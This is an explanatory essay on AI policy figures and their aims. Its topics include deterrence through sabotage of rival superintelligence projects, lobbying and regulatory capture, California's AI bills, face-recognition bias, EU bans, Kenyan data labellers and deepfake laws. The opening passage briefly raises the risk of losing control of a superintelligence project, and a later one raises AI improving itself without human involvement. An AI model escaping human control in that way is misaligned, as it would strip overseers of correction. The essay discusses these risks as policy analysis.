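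In March 2025 Hendrycks proposed a way to live with the rivalry in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Its central idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the United States came close to superintelligence, China would have reason to fear American domination or, should the Americans lose control of the project, a worldwide disaster. China could spy on the project, then sabotage the training run by cyberattack and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The United States could do the same to China. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that because both sides know this, neither will rush to build superintelligence. It advises governments to agree on clear steps of escalation and to build large data centres away from cities. The other two parts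 of the strategy are keeping chips and powerful models from terrorists, and making more chips at home.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can see a missile launch and still strike back. A dangerous advance in AI may be only a better training method, which satellites can't photograph. Jason Ross Arnold argued in the publication AI Frontiers that a state could therefore miss the advance, or attack over one that never happened. It is also unclear how much progress should trigger sabotage, and sabotage might only delay a project whose computers are spread over many sites. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't have to be perfect to be better than the alternatives. That may be true, but a scheme that depends on correctly judging a rival's secret research is least reliable in a crisis.

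Like Yudkowsky's essay, the paper contemplates attacks on data centres. But Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to enforce a ban that also bound its members, while Hendrycks and his co-authors expect each power to keep building and to threaten the others. In June 2025 Wang joined Meta to lead its new superintelligence laboratory, a small example of how strong the competition is.

### Whittlestone, Harris and the limits of promises

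Whittlestone, who led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted people outside the companies to have power over them. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside red teaming and better protection against theft of their models. Whittlestone told TIME that this was a good start, but she hoped the coming British summit would lead to real oversight, "not just relying on pinky promises from companies". Usually only the company itself knows when it has broken such a promise. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more voluntary commitments, from 16 companies.

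Whittlestone also doubted the companies' usual reason for hurrying, that great benefits were close. She presented herself as someone who took extreme risks seriously without the conflicts of interest of people in industry. But she wasn't fully independent of the companies. GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* page features two papers she co-wrote in 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, both with co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The collaboration didn't make her proposals weak, since *Frontier AI Regulation* discusses licensing as one way to enforce safety standards.

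Whittlestone thought it was a mistake to divide AI risks into near-term and long-term. In a 2020 paper, she and Carina Prunkl pointed out that these labels combine several separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon it does harm, how certain the harm is and how bad it would be. Disinformation, for example, doesn't require superintelligence, but it might do extreme damage to democracy over decades. Many remedies also apply to both kinds of risk. An inspector with access to a company's models can test whether they show racial bias and whether they help people make weapons.

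She acknowledged that the shared remedies still leave some trade-offs, because an inspector's time is limited. Although she had mostly worked on extreme risks, by September 2023 she worried that British policy had shifted too far towards security threats and was neglecting inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power.

Harris, co-founder and now president of the Center for Humane Technology, based his argument on social media. He told TIME that the recommendation systems of Facebook and similar companies were society's first contact with AI. The companies competed for attention, which led to addiction, bullying and damage to democracy. They were competing again over generative AI, a more powerful product. Developers told themselves that if they didn't build it, somebody worse would, and Harris compared this reasoning with the race for the first nuclear weapons.

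The comparison with social media is useful for understanding incentives, since a company may keep a product it knows is harmful because being more careful would lose it customers. It is much less useful for understanding extinction, because there was never a risk of social media acting against its owners. TIME credited Harris with releasing the March 2023 pause letter, but the Future of Life Institute published it and he was one of the signatories. No laboratory paused after the letter. His organisation later advised on a Florida mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, which was a more direct way to make a company pay for harm.

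### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asked for

Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy in 2023, wanted governments to be able to measure AI for themselves. He and Whittlestone had argued for this in a 2021 paper. In April 2023 Anthropic asked Congress for an extra $15 million for NIST, where Elham Tabassi worked. In July Clark told the UN Security Council that governments couldn't leave AI development to companies alone.

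Clark told Axios (2024) that he was uneasy about how much more Anthropic knew about the technology than legislators did. He wanted to make AI "boring", with uniform tests like those in other industries. He thought it was too early to design complex rules when governments were starting from almost nothing. The advice was reasonable, but it also delayed the point at which a government might tell Anthropic to stop.

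OpenAI asked for stronger regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license and audit the most capable models. Anna Makanju, a former White House adviser, led the company's policy work, but Altman was its main advocate. The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) reported that he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress. In Brussels, however, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* revealed that the company had argued against treating general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the AI Act.

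Google wanted existing regulators to oversee AI, rather than a single AI agency. In June 2023 it told the US Commerce Department that NIST should advise those regulators, so that a bank regulator would deal with AI in banking and a health regulator with AI in medicine. In Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023), Google's James Manyika said he shared many of the concerns behind the pause letter but doubted that a pause would address them. He said Google was trying to be "bold and responsible", and that companies and governments needed to work together on problems such as lost jobs. Asked whether a commercial race, which Hendrycks would have called the main danger, was compatible with responsibility, Manyika replied that Google was going at its own pace.

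### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting it. The argument is that regulation can burden start-ups more than large companies. Suppose a licence costs $10 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with billions to spend will hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million loses half its money. The large company may also help write the tests.

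The companies replied that licensing should apply only above a high threshold of capability, exempting small developers and most open-source projects. This answers the objection well for a start-up building a medical chatbot, but less well for a company about to catch up with OpenAI, which would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. Still, large companies' support for licensing doesn't make it wrong. If the most capable models are dangerous, any sensible rule will apply mainly to the few companies that can build them, and some loss of competition may be justified.

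Responses to California's AI bills revealed motives better than speeches did. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, whose sponsors included the political arm of Hendrycks's centre and Encode Justice, the youth organisation founded by another Shaper, Sneha Revanur. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anna Eshoo and seven other Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. He did so that September, objecting that it singled out expensive models without considering whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

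| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers using over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
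| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

Both bills spared small developers, so neither fits the claim that large firms use regulation to hurt start-ups. OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because such rules should be federal, but it had earlier asked for licences in Washington, and SB 1047 didn't require any. A more plausible criticism is that OpenAI supported strict regulation mainly while it was hypothetical. Anthropic's record is more consistent, although it too preferred the version that gave the state less power to act before any harm occurred.

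In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Fortune (2025) found his testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, reports that OpenAI spent $1.02 million lobbying Congress in the first quarter of 2026 and worked with the White House on the voluntary framework in the June executive order.

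The companies' leaders then began asking for more. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman complained that Congress had never set up the "basic framework" he had expected after his 2023 testimony. Later in September, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown that month, and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, but he opposed a general pause.

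This goes well beyond the testing and standards that Clark wanted in 2023. One reason is that AI may begin to improve itself without human involvement, which Clark told policymakers in 2026 could be two years away, according to TIME. He now runs the Anthropic Institute, a part of the company that publishes its findings about such risks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, as he had called an essay by Clark in 2025. In January, Amodei had given critics some support by naming AI companies as a serious risk in an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If he is right about that, the public has good reason to want binding rules that Anthropic does not write.

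### Schmidt and the Wadhwanis

Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, wanted the US government to spend more on AI and adopt it faster, especially in the armed forces, because he feared that China would otherwise get ahead. In 2024 TIME reported that he had called for an "Apollo program for the age of AI". The Special Competitive Studies Project, which he co-founded in 2021, promotes such policies in Washington, and Fortune (2025) described him as its chair and main funder. He also funded research on AI's risks and benefits through AI2050, a programme he chaired with Manyika, committing $125 million to it in 2022. Schmidt's two aims are compatible only if a country can compete hard in chips and weapons without also racing to build superintelligence. He and Hendrycks recommended roughly that approach in 2025.

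Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani focused on people the American and Chinese companies had little reason to serve. By 2023 they had committed $60 million to Wadhwani AI, a non-profit institute in Mumbai that builds tools for health care, education and farming with governments in poorer countries. One of its programs estimates which tuberculosis patients are likely to abandon treatment, so that health workers can give them more support. The brothers needed governments as partners more than as regulators, because such a program reaches patients only if public clinics use it.

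## What did those fighting harms already being done want?

The Wadhwanis worried that too little AI was reaching poor people. Eight other Shapers focused on people AI had already hurt, such as Black Americans arrested after a false face match, or Kenyans who read descriptions of child abuse for a living. Most of the eight wanted something specific that a legislature, court or employer could grant. The campaign against faked sexual images won the most, with new laws in the United States and the EU, but Congress still has not limited police use of face recognition.

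### Buolamwini and face recognition

As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini noticed that face-analysis software worked worse on her face than on those of her lighter-skinned classmates. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined how common the problem was by testing three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Most people in existing photo collections had light skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale.

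| Share of faces misclassified | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The programs' overall accuracy of 88% to 94% hid the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but well over half of each program's mistakes. Poorer photographs from some African parliaments might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were good and the members' skin varied most. Microsoft's only mistakes there were on darker-skinned women. The companies could fix much of the problem once someone had measured it. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later in 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% and IBM's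 to 17%.

Guessing a person's sex is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Face recognition also has gaps, though they vary a lot between programs. NIST (2019) found that some programs had no large gap in false matches when searching a database, and that these were among the most accurate.

The technology has improved much since then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that by January 2025 the best program missed about one true match in 800 when the photographs were good. False matches remain far more uneven across groups. Across ten leading programs, the false match rate for West Africans averaged 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. The top program wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and one in 50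 among West African women over 65. If police used it at that setting to compare a suspect with 10,000 other people from the same group, they could expect fewer than one false match for the men and about 200 for the women.

Those ratios may be too high, because some groups were small and some photographs may have been labeled with the wrong name. The chief scientist of one face-recognition company told the Federation that the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times. But the tests used much better pictures than police usually get from a security camera.

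By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches, mostly of Black people. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage wasn't pregnant. The police could have avoided arresting her by looking at the footage, though better software might also have prevented the match.

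Buolamwini wanted limits on the use of face recognition as well as better software. In TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*, she asked Congress to pass the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology until Congress specifically allowed it. She also wrote, in TIME's *The Face Is the Final Frontier of Privacy* (2023), that airport staff should tell passengers they can refuse face scans, and that agencies and airlines should face penalties for pressuring them. Her campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, had surveyed 191 travellers. About 89% had seen no sign about face recognition, and only three said anyone had told them they could opt out. The respondents weren't a random sample, but an airline can't assume passengers consent because they didn't refuse if they don't know they can.

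Congress didn't pass the moratorium. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini* credits her research with compelling three large technology companies to stop selling face recognition to police. That is probably too strong. Her research gave IBM, Amazon and Microsoft a reason to stop, but the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd explain why they announced their decisions in June 2020. Police could still buy from specialist firms such as Clearview AI. About a tenth of US police departments now use face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and immigration officers use it to check people's status.

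### Chander and the European bans

Sarah Chander objected even to accurate face recognition, because a network of cameras using it would let the police follow anybody across a city. She led work on the AI Act at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and coordinated a coalition of 150 organisations, according to *Sarah Chander*, a profile from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS). The coalition wanted the Act to ban some uses of AI entirely, because safeguards would still leave the police and border agencies with the technology.

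Migrants were a particular concern. Chander and Smith (2023) asked the EU to ban discriminatory profiling in migration procedures, as well as forecasts used for pushbacks, in which border guards force people back over a border without hearing their asylum claims. They also wanted the law to treat the handheld devices police use to check fingerprints or faces as high-risk.

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live face recognition in public places, but not for the bans on migration profiling and forecasting. Chander and her colleague Ella Jakubowska praised its stand on mass surveillance and complained about the gaps, as Social Europe's *Sarah Chander* records. National governments then bargained for exceptions, and the final law included much less of what the campaign wanted.

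| What the campaign wanted banned | What the AI Act did |
|---|---|
| Live face recognition in public | Banned for police, except to find victims or missing people, prevent a specific grave threat or locate suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Face recognition on recorded footage | Allowed as a high-risk use, normally with permission from a court or other authority |
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education, but not for police or border guards |
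| Predictive policing | Banned when it judges a person's risk of offending from profiling alone; forecasts about places allowed |
| Migration profiling and forecasts used for pushbacks | No specific ban; some migration tools count as high-risk |

The first row shows a real gain, because the final law added conditions to the exceptions already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. But a city that installs the cameras for one permitted purpose also has the equipment for the others.

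The migration campaigners concluded in EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* that the Act had failed people on the move. The Centre for Peace Studies' *A dangerous precedent* lists further losses, including exemptions for police and national security and a delay until 2030 for the EU's large databases. Europe may still export AI systems it bans at home. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for other high-risk migration tools until December 2027. Fathallah's *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* (2026) notes that the stated purpose of the amendments was to lighten the burden on businesses. But at the border, the delay mainly helps governments. Chander now directs Equinox, a racial-justice organisation she co-founded, and has continued to campaign with the migration coalition.

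### Mathenge and the workers behind ChatGPT

Richard Mathenge objected to how companies make AI. In 2021 he led a team in Nairobi that worked for OpenAI through Sama, an outsourcing company. According to TheWrap, the team spent nine hours a day, five days a week, reading sexually explicit text and sorting it into categories such as child sexual abuse material. OpenAI needed the labels to train a program that could recognise such text and keep it away from ChatGPT's users. Other Sama workers did the same with descriptions of violence. Many said the work left them with lasting psychological problems and that Sama gave them too little counselling. Sama disputed this.

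Mathenge put workers' pay at about $1 an hour, and Kantrowitz (2023) reported in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* that some earned less. OpenAI gave a figure of $12.50. Both figures can be true, because $12.50 was the hourly rate OpenAI paid Sama, which said the money also had to cover its buildings, managers and other costs. In a January 2023 investigation, TIME put workers' take-home pay between $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16% of what OpenAI paid. OpenAI could have required a minimum wage for the labellers in its contract, whatever Sama's other costs were.

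On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union (Duke Science & Society, *150 African Workers for ChatGPT, TikTok and Facebook Vote to Unionize*). They had similar complaints even though they worked for different employers. That July, four former ChatGPT moderators petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their treatment, according to Rowe's *Kenya* (2023). They also wanted the law to recognise exposure to harmful content as a hazard of the job, so that employers would have to protect people from it.

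The union has survived, and TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024), a profile of its chairperson, reports that it had more than 400 members. Sundance Collab's *Richard Mathenge* describes Mathenge as one of the union's founders. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, workers still demand fair pay and transparent contracts, and some say they lose money when they miss targets on difficult material. A second group, the Data Labelers Association, now organises people who label data for AI.

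The main court cases concern Facebook, not ChatGPT. In 2023, 184 moderators sued Facebook's owner, Meta, along with Sama and another contractor, over their dismissal and working conditions. Their lawyer is Mercy Mutemi, the subject of the Ford Foundation's *Mercy Mutemi*. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that didn't employ the moderators directly. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this argument and let the cases go on, without deciding whether the moderators' complaints were true. The ruling matters to ChatGPT's former labellers because OpenAI didn't employ them directly either.

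The Kenyan government has been less helpful. In December 2024 President William Ruto, who wanted more outsourcing jobs, said he was changing the law to protect the companies that provide them from being sued. Workers also have limited bargaining power when a client can move its contract to another country.

### Whittaker on data, agents and private messages

Meredith Whittaker thought low pay, surveillance and the power of a few companies had a common cause. She worked at Google for 13 years, helped lead staff protests there, and became president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal in 2022. She told TIME that modern AI needs amounts of data and computing power that only the richest technology companies have. They got both by collecting information about people to sell advertising. These resources let them enter almost any market and train AI on the writing and art of millions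 of people without asking. In TechSpot's *AI is a surveillance technology, says Signal boss*, she says AI "requires the surveillance business model".

Her argument is strongest on computing power and weaker on data, because companies train language models largely on public text, which a start-up with no advertising business can also collect. Anyone can also download some models and run them privately. But in a 2023 paper, Whittaker, David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West argued that free models don't break the big companies' hold, because the companies still control the computers, the development tools and the routes to customers.

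She has since concentrated on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent asked to book a concert and tell your friends may need your browser, bank card, calendar and messages. Signal encrypts messages so that nobody can read them in transit, but the phone has to decrypt them for its owner. An agent that can see the screen can then read them, and may send them to a company's servers for processing. Your friends lose their privacy too, though they never agreed to use the agent. Whittaker made this case at the SXSW conference in March 2025, and wants operating systems to let apps such as Signal keep agents out.

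Two months later, Signal blocked Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly takes pictures of a Windows user's screen. Microsoft hadn't given app makers a proper way to block it, so Signal used a setting meant to stop people copying films. The setting could interfere with software that blind people use to read the screen, so Signal let users turn it off. It protects messages from one feature on one system, but agents that users deliberately let in are a harder problem.

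Whittaker had opposed a British law that could force messaging services to scan private messages for child abuse material, and said Signal would leave the country rather than weaken its encryption. In September 2023, the day before TIME published its list, the government told Parliament that the regulator would not require scanning until it was technically feasible, but the power to require it stayed in the law. Whittaker was still Signal's president in June 2026, according to Berliner Festspiele's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026).

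### Artists, faked images, cameras and bail

Kelly McKernan, a painter in Nashville, found that people had typed the artist's name into the image generator Midjourney more than 12,000 times to get pictures in McKernan's style. In January 2023 McKernan, Sarah Andersen and Karla Ortiz sued Midjourney, Stability AI and the art site DeviantArt. They said the companies had trained image generators on billions of pictures without permission, and they wanted consent, credit and payment. Judge William Orrick dismissed McKernan's copyright claim that October because McKernan hadn't registered the paintings with the US Copyright Office. After the artists revised the complaint and others joined, he let the main copyright claims proceed in August 2024. The court later moved the trial from September 2026 to April 2027. Copyright doesn't protect an artist's style, so the artists have to show that the companies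 unlawfully copied particular works.

Nina Jankowicz studied disinformation and briefly led a US government board on it in 2022 before a campaign of abuse drove her out. She then discovered that people had made deepfake sexual videos of her. In a June 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, she argued that people use such videos to push women out of public life, and she asked for laws against them. The American Sunlight Project, which she founded in 2024, found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women.

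Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025, with only two votes against it in the House. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Digital-rights groups warned that people could abuse the procedure to remove lawful material, because platforms rushing to meet the deadline will tend to delete material before checking it. The Act punishes publication, so it does less about the programs that make the images. The EU's new ban covers those programs.

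John Honovich's trade publication, IPVM, tests security equipment and takes no advertising from manufacturers. In 2020 it found a document showing that the Chinese companies Huawei and Megvii had tested software that could send an alarm when a camera recognised a Uyghur, a member of a Muslim minority that China has persecuted. Huawei said nobody had used the software outside the test. IPVM also reported that AI weapons scanners from an American company, Evolv, missed knives. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of misleading its customers, and a settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. Honovich's method did not depend on a new AI law, because misleading buyers was already illegal.

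Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, aged 15, to oppose a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised estimates of a defendant's risk. She feared the estimates would be biased against Black people. Voters rejected the measure, though many did so for other reasons, and the bail industry had funded much of the campaign against it. After ChatGPT appeared, her group, now called Encode, added the dangers of frontier AI to its work and co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. It also kept campaigning against sexual deepfakes. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's private communications as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Encode called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics.

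### Present harms or extinction risk?

Many people working on present harms thought the extinction warnings of 2023 were making their work harder. In her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini argued that putting hypothetical dangers first takes money and legislators' attention away from people AI is already hurting. In the Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), she also challenged technology leaders who talk about "alignment" while neglecting bias. Margaret Mitchell, one of TIME's Thinkers, believed that talk of doom helps AI companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are. A company can also promise to study a future danger at little cost, whereas paying data workers properly would raise its costs immediately.

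This may describe some executives, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut their companies down. A warning can also be true even if a company benefits from it. Hendrycks replied to the critics in 2023 that society can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring future dangers would be as reckless as ignoring present ones. Buolamwini didn't oppose work on the risks of deadly AI. She wrote that companies that feared their products could end humanity might start by not releasing them.

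There is some evidence on whether concern about an AI catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. However, a few headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage. The experiments also measured public opinion, while Buolamwini's claim was about money and legislators' time, which are more limited.

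The legislative record is mixed. The Take It Down Act passed easily two years after the extinction statement, while Congress still had no law on extinction risk. Encode has worked on both kinds of harm with a small staff. The critics have a better example in Britain, where the government said its renamed AI Safety Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the crime and security threats that ministers put first are also present dangers, so it is hard to blame the change on fear of extinction.
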